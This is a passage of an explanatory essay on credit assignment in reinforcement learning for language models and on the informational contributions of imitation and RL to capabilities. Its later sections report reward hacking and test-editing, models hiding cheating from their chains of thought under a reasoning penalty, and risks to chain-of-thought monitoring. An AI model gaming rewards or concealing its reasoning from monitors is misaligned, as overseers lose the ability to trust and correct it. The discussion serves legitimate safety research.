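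The other reason is averaging. Suppose the model has reached a point $s$ from which it succeeds with probability $V(s)$, and that its chance becomes $Q(s,a)$ if it takes step $a$ next. If every token gets the final reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$, then step $a$ receives on average

$$\mathbb{E}[R-b \mid s,a] = \big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big) + \big(V(s)-b\big)$$

The first bracket is how much the step changed the chance of success, which is the credit it should get. The second is the same for every step the model could have taken at that point, so, like any baseline, it has no effect on average. With enough attempts, the plain policy gradient therefore moves the model in the same direction as perfect step-by-step credit would. GRPO only approximates this because it also divides by the standard deviation. Accurate credit for steps reduces the number of attempts needed, but it doesn't change what the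 model is learning to do.

The saving can be large. If one step leads to success 70% of the time and its alternative 50%, about 50 attempts with each are enough to separate them by two standard errors. If the rates are 52% and 50%, it takes about 5,000 attempts with each. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts allow a lot of averaging. The attempts being averaged don't all have to come from the same problem, because the model uses the same parameters for similar steps in other problems.

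### Credit for three steps

Suppose Ana has read 12 pages a day for 5 days and wants to finish her 200-page book in another 7. She needs to read 20 pages a day. A model makes a subtraction error and answers 21. To find out which step was responsible, one can stop the solution at each point, have the model finish it 100 times from there, and count the right answers. The counts here are invented:

| Point in the solution | Continuations that reach 20 | Credit for the step |
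|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 60 of 100 | |
| After "12 × 5 = 60" | 80 of 100 | +0.2 |
| After "200 − 60 = 150" | 10 of 100 | −0.7 |
| After "150 ÷ 7 is about 21" | 0 of 100 | −0.1 |

The credits add up to −0.6, which is the reward of 0 minus the initial 0.6 chance of success. With a baseline of 0.6, uniform credit would give −0.6 to each of the three steps, including the correct first one. The second step doesn't get all of the negative credit because the model sometimes corrects the mistake later.

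This precision takes a lot of computation. The table requires 300 continuations for a single attempt, with none after the final answer because nothing remains to be sampled. Ten continuations per point would take less computation, but the standard error of the first step's credit would then be about 0.2, as large as the credit itself. Step credit is worthwhile only if training on it improves the model more than spending the same computation on complete new attempts.

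### Value networks, resampling and resets

PPO's second network, called a value network, estimates the chance of success without sampling continuations. *VinePPO* (2025) tests these networks on reasoning problems and finds that they often predict poorly and barely beat random guessing when comparing alternative steps. This helps explain why GRPO could drop the value network and still do well. PPO's step credit was often bad, so comparing PPO with GRPO is a poor test of how much good step credit helps.

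*VinePPO* keeps PPO but replaces the network's predictions with sampled continuations, as in the table. On GSM8K and MATH, it reached higher accuracy than PPO and the other baselines in as little as a third of the training time, including the extra sampling. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so the model seems to have overfit less.

Those solutions are short, however. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) needed 100 GPU-hours to sample continuations for just 30 AIME problems, from at most 40 points in each solution. Cutting the continuations short saves computation but loses many that would have reached the right answer.

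Their own method estimates credit without generating any more text. It splits a finished attempt into segments and measures how much each segment raises the model's probability of writing the known answer and a reference solution. After 500 training steps on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the results were:

| | Before RL | GRPO | *RREDCoT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
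| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |

The largest difference between *RREDCoT* and GRPO is less than two problems out of 30, and *RREDCoT* used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. *RREDCoT* also had a written solution to compare against, which GRPO did not, so even a clear win wouldn't show that better credit assignment was the cause.

Samanta and colleagues instead draw the extra samples from the point of a suspected mistake. In their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model writes its solution in marked steps. When an attempt fails, the same model rereads it and picks out the likely first wrong step. The software cuts the text just before that step, and the model writes four new endings. Training compares these endings with one another and updates only on the new text, because all four share the same beginning. Four ordinary attempts make up the rest of the group. As a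 control, the researchers trained models that went back to a random step.

Going back to the right places can provably help a lot in a simplified setting. If a tenth of the points a model passes through offer real room for improvement, and a perfect detector finds them, an update needs 100 times fewer samples and its guaranteed improvement is ten times larger. Real models are worse than this at finding their own mistakes. On programming problems, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, about half of the restarts came too late, after the first error. At least one of the four endings succeeded 28.7% of the time when the retained text was sound, compared with 16.3% when it already contained the error.

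The researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. Some of the results were:

| Test | Model | Before RL | GRPO | Random restart | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Qwen2.5-14B | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step facts) | Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| Physics | Qwen2.5-14B | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
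| Physics | OLMo-3-7B | 45.4% | 42.3% | 33.9% | 54.5% |
| Materials science | OLMo-3-7B | 44.6% | 51.3% | 37.9% | 55.9% |

SRPO did best on most of the tests, but no method improved Qwen on the kind of problem it was trained on. One would expect better credit assignment to help there first, so the gains on science questions may have another cause, such as practice at following a solution through to an answer. The scores also varied widely between runs. Qwen's physics score with SRPO had a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

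The programming experiment is more convincing. Every method got eight attempts per problem. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times as fast and finished with a higher pass rate, while random restarts did about as well as GRPO. The random restarts used the same kind of shared beginnings as SRPO, so SRPO's advantage must have come mostly from choosing where to restart.

### Rewards for individual steps

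A process reward is another way to give steps credit, and research on it predates R1. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared supervision of each step with supervision of the final answer alone, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The paper counted imitation of human solutions as process supervision because it gives the model a target for every step. With a majority vote over several answers, the model got 22.3% of problems wrong after imitation and 23.5% wrong after RL on final answers alone. But among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% contained faulty reasoning after imitation and 19.8% after RL.

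Uesato and colleagues then trained reward models to score solutions, and used them both for RL and for choosing among samples. Their lowest error rates were 12.7% for final answers and 3.4% for reasoning. Even a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right scored steps much as people did. Evidently a second model could learn something about steps from final answers alone, at least on short problems.

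Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more human judgements, labelling about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by models based on GPT-4. They trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on final answers. For each of 500 MATH problems, they sampled 1,860 solutions and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The selected answer was right for 78.2% of the problems with the process reward model and 72.4% with the outcome reward model. A majority vote reached 69.6%.

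Lightman and colleagues tested selection among finished solutions. They didn't train the solution-writing model with RL, though people often cite this result as evidence for process rewards in RL. A reward model can be good at selecting solutions and still be a poor training signal, because a model in training keeps changing its solutions in whatever way raises the score.

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers generated them automatically. Math-Shepherd, for example, samples continuations from each step and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. This is the calculation in the three-step example, and Zhang accordingly treats process reward models as a form of credit assignment. In Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, methods that score steps or longer segments are the mainstream of research on credit within a chain of thought. Some of these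 methods have the model criticise its own steps, which it may overrate. Outside that research, uniform credit still dominates. Ielanskyi and colleagues describe GRPO as the most popular choice for RL on language models.

Step rewards call for caution partly because models can game them. Suppose a grader scores each step from 0 to 1 and training adds up the scores. A correct three-step solution with 0.9 for each step earns 2.7. A solution with one good step at 0.9, one serious error at 0.1 and five harmless restatements of the question at 0.9 each earns 5.5. The process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also adds up the scores of later steps, although it normalises them first. Zhang describes a method called PURE that uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum. The correct solution then gets 0.9 and the padded one 0.1. But if the grader gives every dead end a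 low score, using the minimum could penalise a model that explores and recovers as much as one that never corrects its mistake.

Even a perfectly accurate grader can reward the wrong thing if it scores the chance of success after each step instead of the change in that chance. In the example about Ana's book, a model that had written "12 × 5 = 60" could repeat it and collect another 0.8 each time, even though its chance of success hadn't changed. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this problem can arise even when the number of steps is fixed. In the task they construct, the behaviour that maximises the sum of these chances falls short of the best possible reward by at least a third, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding the change in the chance of success doesn't alter which behaviour is best.

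### How much a final reward reveals about the steps

The main theorem of Jia and colleagues is about how much data each kind of supervision needs. They consider a fixed collection of attempts in which each step has its own true reward, but the learner sees only the total for each attempt. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then uses them as if someone had graded every step.

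This seems hopeless at first, because an estimate that is too high for one step and too low for another can still give the right total. But suppose two different beginnings lead to the same situation, from which there are two possible endings. If the estimated totals are right for all four combinations, any error in the first beginning must equal the error in the second, since each cancels the error in the same ending. The comparison between the beginnings is then correct. Jia and colleagues extend this argument to long chains and random data:

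$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true average reward of a model $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its estimate from the filled-in step rewards, $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The constant $C$ measures coverage and is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some step in some situation and how often the data includes that step in that situation. Learning from graded steps also requires good coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from final rewards instead increases the data required by at most a factor polynomial in $H$.

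The theorem requires that the attempts were collected in advance, that they cover what the trained model will do, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. GRPO keeps sampling new attempts, a case that Jia and colleagues leave open. The polynomial factor can also be large in practice, since for a fixed error the bound on $n$ grows with $H^3$, and ten times as many steps could require 1,000 times as many attempts. The theorem bounds the number of examples but not the computing time, and learning from final answers did worst on computing time in the proofs by Joshi and colleagues.

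Coverage is the most serious difficulty for language models. The argument works only if different beginnings can lead to the same situation, but for a language model the situation is normally all the text so far, and two different texts stay different however they continue. Suppose a solution has 20 two-way choices, the data contains each option half the time, and the best model always chooses correctly. $C$ would be 2 if a situation were just a position in the solution, but it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, if a situation includes all the earlier choices. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole attempts. This makes the bound useless, so graded steps might have a large advantage after all.

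Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that final outcomes can indeed be exponentially worse under other conditions. Emadi assumes that each later step makes the effects of a good and a bad earlier step harder to tell apart, shrinking the signal by a factor $\eta$. With $n$ samples and an initial signal of strength $\Delta^2$, one can judge steps up to roughly

$$\frac{\log(n\Delta^2)}{\log(1/\eta)}$$

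steps before the end. With 10,000 samples, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, this is about 47 steps, and doubling the samples adds only about four. More attempts at the same problem help even less if their outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, no number of them is worth more than ten independent ones. Checks along the way restart the count, and Emadi shows that even spacing is best when the signal fades at a constant rate.

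Emadi's result could also explain bad value networks. If outcomes carry almost no information about early steps, the best a network can do with its data is predict nearly the same chance of success after each one.

Whether the signal fades this way depends on the problem. A wrong number in the first line of a calculation often ruins the answer however many lines follow. The effect of an early mistake shrinks when later steps often fail for unrelated reasons, or when the model often recovers. In the two-chain task, random long jumps erased the effect of earlier steps, and including short problems fixed this without grading steps.

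### Long tasks with tools

Credit is harder to assign when a model acts as an agent, using tools over many turns. According to Zhang, an agent fixing a software bug may take 20 to 100 turns and generate 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, with a single reward at the end. One wrong tool call on turn 3 can ruin the task, and uniform credit then penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the mistake itself.

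It is unclear how much noise this adds. Zhang estimates in one section that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but in a later section rejects any general rule based on length. The later view seems right, since near-certain tokens add little noise however many there are. Still, Zhang reports that agents trained only on a final reward have fallen into repetitive, safe behaviour, and that ordinary PPO failed to learn multi-turn tasks on which a method that credits turns separately succeeded.

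The methods that work for mathematics don't transfer easily to agents. Sampling new continuations requires returning to an earlier point, which is simple when that point is text. But an agent may have changed files, sent a message or loaded a web page that has since been updated, so the software would have to restore the whole environment. Steps are also harder to check, because one can verify a line of algebra, but whether a search query was good depends on what it returned. An action can also look bad in hindsight even if it was the best choice given what the agent knew.

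Zhang therefore finds that agents need different methods, and 31 of the 56 core methods in the survey target agents or a mixture of settings. AgentPRM brings back the learned value network that *VinePPO* had replaced, because repeating real tool calls is impractical. It reports eight times the sample efficiency of training a process reward model on sampled continuations. SWEET-RL trains a critic to score each turn using information hidden from the agent, such as the correct answer. Other methods ask a language model, after the task ends, how the task would have gone if the agent had acted differently on a given turn.

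Such a judgement may be useful for training, but it is the language model's guess about an event that never happened. Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent succeeds at every task and runs the program's tests before editing in half of them. An unrecorded fact, such as which version of a library was installed, might determine both whether the agent runs the tests and whether running them affects its success. The log would be the same whether running the tests raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points or lowers it by 50. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to restore the same starting state, including the unrecorded fact, and try both running the tests and skipping them.

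## How much each kind of training contributes, and what that means for oversight

A model may learn its steps by imitation, while RL makes it use them well. In the essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that imitation accounts for much more of what models can do, comparing RL to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest in the same room.

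Byrnes counts both pretraining and SFT as imitation, with one exception. If one company trains a model with RL and another fine-tunes its own model on the resulting traces, Byrnes credits RL, because the traces depend on it. The claim is about where abilities come from, so models fine-tuned on R1's traces don't count as evidence for imitation.

### Information per attempt

The first argument is about how much a model can learn from a reward. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the reward only marks it right or wrong, the reward carries on average

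$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at 10%, and only about 0.011 bits at 0.1%, because the result is then almost always the failure one expected. Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for attempts in early reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. The figure falls further as developers train on longer tasks.

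Imitation gives the model a target for every token. A target chosen from 100,000 possible tokens can convey up to 16.6 bits, though far less when the model already gives that token a high probability. By this measure, R1-Zero got very little information from the right-or-wrong marks on its 5.3 million attempts. The marks contain at most one bit each, or about 0.66 megabytes in total, which is less than a typical phone photo.

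Byrnes estimates that if RL used half of a model's training computation, it might supply 0.01% of the information. Byrnes also estimates that RL would account for about 0.01% of the changes to the parameters, unless the learning rates differ a lot. A reader objected to the second estimate, and the objection seems right. The policy gradient adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt, just as imitation does. The reward sets the direction and size of the whole adjustment, so one bit of information can change the parameters a lot.

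Byrnes's second argument is that chains of thought are still readable. Human text is mostly readable, so imitating it produces readable steps. A reward for the final answer doesn't keep the steps readable, so a model that RL had thoroughly reshaped should write something closer to a string of unrelated word fragments. Current models sometimes write oddly, but their chains of thought are much more readable than that.

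The third argument is that AI companies still pay for text for their models to imitate, including reasoning traces written by experts. Byrnes cites an estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per company for "data", but the estimate also covers RL tasks, and Byrnes couldn't separate the two. The spending shows that imitation remains useful to these companies, but not that it contributes more than RL.

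Byrnes also uses some of the experiments on repeated sampling, power sampling and turning on specific kinds of reasoning steps, but warns that they involve models older and smaller than today's best.

### 322 bits and 10 bits

To compare the two stages, Byrnes uses an invented example. A program that picks tokens at random has a $10^{-100}$ chance of completing some task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and RL raises it from there to 90%. Counting how many times each stage doubles the chance of success gives

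$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}}\approx 322 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}}\approx 10$$

Byrnes calls these "bits of selection". They measure how far the model has moved on one task, unlike the bits in the rewards, which measure how much information the model received from training. Imitation accounts for about 97% of the bits of selection.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. Many of the 322 doublings only get the model from random tokens to grammatical sentences. Suppose we start instead with a model that writes fluent English but knows little mathematics, and has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Imitation then supplies about 20 doublings, and RL still supplies 10.

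RL can also contribute more bits on longer tasks. In the earlier example with 20 steps, RL raised the chance of finishing from $10^{-20}$ to 36%, a gain of about 65 bits. Byrnes anticipates this and replies that a longer answer is also much harder to produce from random tokens, so imitation still supplies far more. That is correct, but when the baseline is random tokens, pretraining will contribute more bits on nearly any long task, whatever RL taught the model.

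The two contributions also depend on each other. RL needs imitation to produce successful attempts that it can reinforce, and without RL, the model in the example would fail 999 times out of 1,000. Byrnes accepts that the last 10 bits matter enormously in practice. The calculation supports the narrower claim that RL selects from a range of possibilities that imitation has already greatly reduced.

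### Objections to counting bits

Some bits of information affect a model's behavior more than others. One reader pointed out that pretraining uses many bits on facts, such as which pastry a particular Norwegian bakery is known for, while a model's goals and general ways of reasoning may take very few. The same reader could write a complete RL training program in 500 lines of Python. If RL mostly changes goals and strategy, a tiny share of the information could determine how the model behaves.

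Byrnes agreed with much of this but replied that imitation also shapes goals. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. That isn't quite a goal, but once the model can use tools, the same kind of continuation can turn into action. Byrnes also revised a heading after publication, replacing the claim that an hour of computing spent on RL should contribute orders of magnitude less to a model's capabilities with the claim that it conveys less information. The correction was right because the argument about bits never established the stronger claim.

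Another reader asked why companies would put 20% or more of their training computation (itself a guess) into RL if it added so little. Byrnes answered that RL makes a small change that happens to improve exactly what the companies care about. Getting the same change through imitation would cost them much less, and they do this whenever a suitable teacher model exists, but distillation can't produce a model better than all existing ones.

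There is also an economic answer. A company should divide its computation so that the next hour is worth about the same in pretraining as in RL. That split is weak evidence of how much each stage has contributed in total. A third reader estimated that ten times as much pretraining now removes only about 11% of the error that more training could still remove. With returns that low, a company might sensibly move computation to RL even if pretraining had supplied nearly everything the model knows.

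### Few bits, but about the right thing

RL also works quickly, and none of this explains why. Beren Millidge addresses this question in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that Byrnes recommends as a complement. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand updates. It sometimes produces strong gains in just ten updates, whereas ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing.

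Millidge's explanation is that pretraining gives the model information about every next token, but most of those tokens have little to do with whether it can complete a given task. For that task, the extra information acts as noise. A reward provides very little information, but all of it is about whether the model succeeded.

This also explains why RL needs a strong base model. RL can make changes that take few bits, but it can't teach a language from nothing. Older RL systems that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen, and they needed vast amounts of play. Developers of language models now often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns by imitation from text that resembles the tasks to come. According to Millidge, this stage is meant to make some attempts succeed, so that rewards carry information,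 and to leave a smaller change for RL to make.

The explanation works less well when Millidge compares RL with repeated SFT on a model's own successes. Millidge argues that details of wording obscure the useful signal in SFT. But filtered imitation and the policy gradient point in the same direction on fresh attempts at a single problem, so wording that doesn't affect success averages out in both. RL's advantage more likely comes from learning from failures and sampling new attempts more often. Millidge does call the essay speculative and notes that a reward can be a very noisy signal even when all of it is relevant.

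A small change to the parameters can also make a large difference to behaviour, as Millidge notes. So even an accurate count of bits or parameter changes wouldn't show how different a model's reasoning had become.

### An algorithm that no text contained

Mathematical results from late 2026 are a harder test, because models have solved problems whose solutions nobody had written down. One of these problems concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a formula holds, where each condition involves at most three variables, such as "x or y or not z". With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ settings to try. Faster methods than trying them all existed, but their running time still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis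 is False*, was that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The notation means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for large enough problems it falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. The algorithm also counts all the settings that work. An internal Claude research model found the algorithm's core on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a formal version exists in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI reported a similar result from one of its own models at about the same time.

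No demonstration can have contained this algorithm, which a large literature assumed didn't exist. This rules out imitation in the narrow sense of reproducing a known solution, but it is consistent with Byrnes's view that models learn concepts and methods from people and RL then adjusts how they use them. The paper cites 92 works, on subjects including tensors, counting problems and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The concepts and methods may well have come from human mathematics, although the references don't show how the model arrived at its idea.

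Byrnes wrote before this result but had already considered earlier AI discoveries. Byrnes thought mathematicians with the right background could understand such proofs using concepts they already had. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and go by playing against itself, went past centuries of human knowledge of those games in training runs of about three days. Byrnes had seen no demonstration that a checkable reward could take a language model equally far from anything people had thought of. The 3-SAT algorithm is a new combination that experts had failed to find, but it is much less clear whether it departs that far from existing ideas.

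The length of the work suggests that imitating ordinary text wasn't enough. Fourteen million tokens is more than 450 times as long as a 30,000-token chain of thought. To make progress over that length, a model has to drop bad approaches, keep track of partial results and recognise promising ideas. RL improved these skills in the smaller experiments. A base model probably couldn't do the same, even with a good prompt.

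But Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, so this is a guess. The model may have learned from expert traces, from RL on shorter mathematics problems, or from earlier models' discoveries. Much of the exploration also happened after training, while the model was working on the problem. Anthropic could separate these causes by testing versions of the model from each stage of training, all with the same number of tokens and the same proof checker. Even if the base model failed, it might have every necessary idea but almost never put them together, as in the 20-step example.

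### Why the steps are readable

The balance between imitation and RL matters for oversight because a readable chain of thought lets people see some of a model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, for reward hacking while it wrote code. GPT-4o could be far more effective as a monitor when it read o3-mini's chain of thought than when it saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

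Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, expects this to last longer than many others do. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Shah gave two sets of reasons, one for why models have to write their reasoning down and one for why people can read it.

The first is about the structure of transformers. While a transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to earlier layers only through the tokens the model writes. Shah calls the number of reasoning steps a model can take in a row without writing anything its "opaque serial depth". This depth is small in a transformer, so when a task needs many steps in a row, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. Shah expects developers to keep the depth small because a small depth makes pretraining efficient. Their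 chips are good at doing many calculations at once but poor at long sequences in which each calculation needs the result of the last.

Pretraining teaches models to reason in the way people write, so they are "born speaking English", as Shah puts it. RL is very inefficient by comparison and seems mainly to teach models when to use steps they already have, as Venhoff and colleagues found. Inventing a language that people couldn't understand would take far more than current RL provides. Shah thinks models will eventually do this, but gave a median estimate of four or five more years of useful monitoring.

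Researchers have also tried a version of chain of thought in which the model passes its probabilities for all possible next tokens back into itself, instead of choosing one token at each step. Shah thinks people could still read much of this by looking at the most likely tokens. They could also keep only the top two tokens at each step and check whether the model still does as well. If it did, the rest probably contained no important hidden reasoning. With enough RL, though, the model might stop using these numbers as word probabilities, and people could no longer read them this way.

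Byrnes argues that models must get most of their abilities from imitation because their chains of thought are readable. Shah reasons partly in the opposite direction, arguing that chains of thought will stay readable because models get most of their abilities from imitation. Both arguments may be right, but using each as evidence for the other would be circular.

### What more RL could change

Both parts of Shah's argument could weaken. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. The term usually means running the same layers several times before writing a token, which gives a model more steps that nobody can read. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *anthropic has some alignment problems* that this can interfere with monitoring.

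How much recurrence interferes with oversight depends on the number of repetitions. If a model with 60 layers ran through all of them four times, it would have 240 stages per token instead of 60. Without any repetition, the same model could go through up to 600,000 stages in a row by writing 10,000 tokens. Modest recurrence would therefore let a model hide short pieces of reasoning, but hard problems would still require a lot of writing. However, the number of repetitions could keep growing. One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that companies accept a small number of unreadable stages per token mainly because pretraining dominates their costs. If RL comes to dominate instead, they will have less reason to accept that limit.

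R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild problem that demonstrations easily fixed. A much longer RL run with a reward that ignores readability could take a model further from ordinary language, and the model might then lose some of its ability with more fine-tuning on readable text.

A chain of thought can also stay readable but become misleading. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used RL to train open models on programming tasks where cheating was possible. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a penalty for drifting from the original model led to models that cheated while their chains of thought discussed solving the problem properly. A plausible reason is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so honest-sounding text kept the penalty low.

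Byrnes also worries about what models try to do. Imitation gives a model roughly human faults. His example is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved badly in a recognisably human way and, he says, had no RL. RL instead rewards whatever raises the score, including ruthless methods, so Byrnes expects more of it to dilute the decency that models pick up from human text. He considers it a bad sign that models already show such behaviour after comparatively little RL. The concern has some support from inside the industry, as Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest RL work because of what the training was teaching its models to do.

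### A penalty on written reasoning

An obvious response is to penalise a model when its chain of thought reveals a plan to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

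| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts fell sharply while the shortcuts themselves became more common, so anyone who judged the run by the model's written reasoning would have thought it had improved greatly. If the signs of hacking track the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80.

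In a comparable run, Google excluded the reasoning from the text the penalty was based on, and the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This suggests the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though the comparison is a single small run. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Credit assignment explains the result well, because the penalty applied to both the shortcut and the sentence that admitted it. A model can avoid part of the penalty by dropping the sentence and still get the reward for the shortcut.

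### Judging steps as well as results

Overseers still have good reason to look at more than the result. A reward for the final answer reinforces every step that led to it, including lucky errors and cheating. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found that right answers more often rested on faulty reasoning after RL on outcomes than after imitation of human solutions. Some of an agent's steps also matter in themselves. If it deletes someone's files while fixing a bug, a working program doesn't make up for the loss.

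One drawback is the time that checking takes. At three quarters of a word per token, the 14 million tokens behind the 3-SAT algorithm come to about 10 million words, which would take a person some 700 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In practice, another model would have to do most of the judging, and a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Mathematical proofs also don't need this judging, because a proof checker can confirm the result however the model found it.

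Judging steps can also limit a model to methods that the judge already recognises. A grader trained on experts' views might have marked down any attempt to find a fast algorithm for 3-SAT as a waste of effort, since most experts believed that none existed. An outcome reward doesn't penalise a method for being unfamiliar, which helps make it useful for discovery but also dangerous for training agents.

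Google's accident suggests basing the reward on what a model does, not on what it writes to itself. Developers can penalise an agent for editing the tests it is supposed to pass, which they can detect from the files, and leave its reasoning out of the reward. They can then use the reasoning to look for problems they missed. But if a monitor keeps finding plans to cheat and the developers keep changing the training until the warnings stop, they are selecting for reasoning that doesn't set off the monitor, even though the reward never depended on the reasoning.
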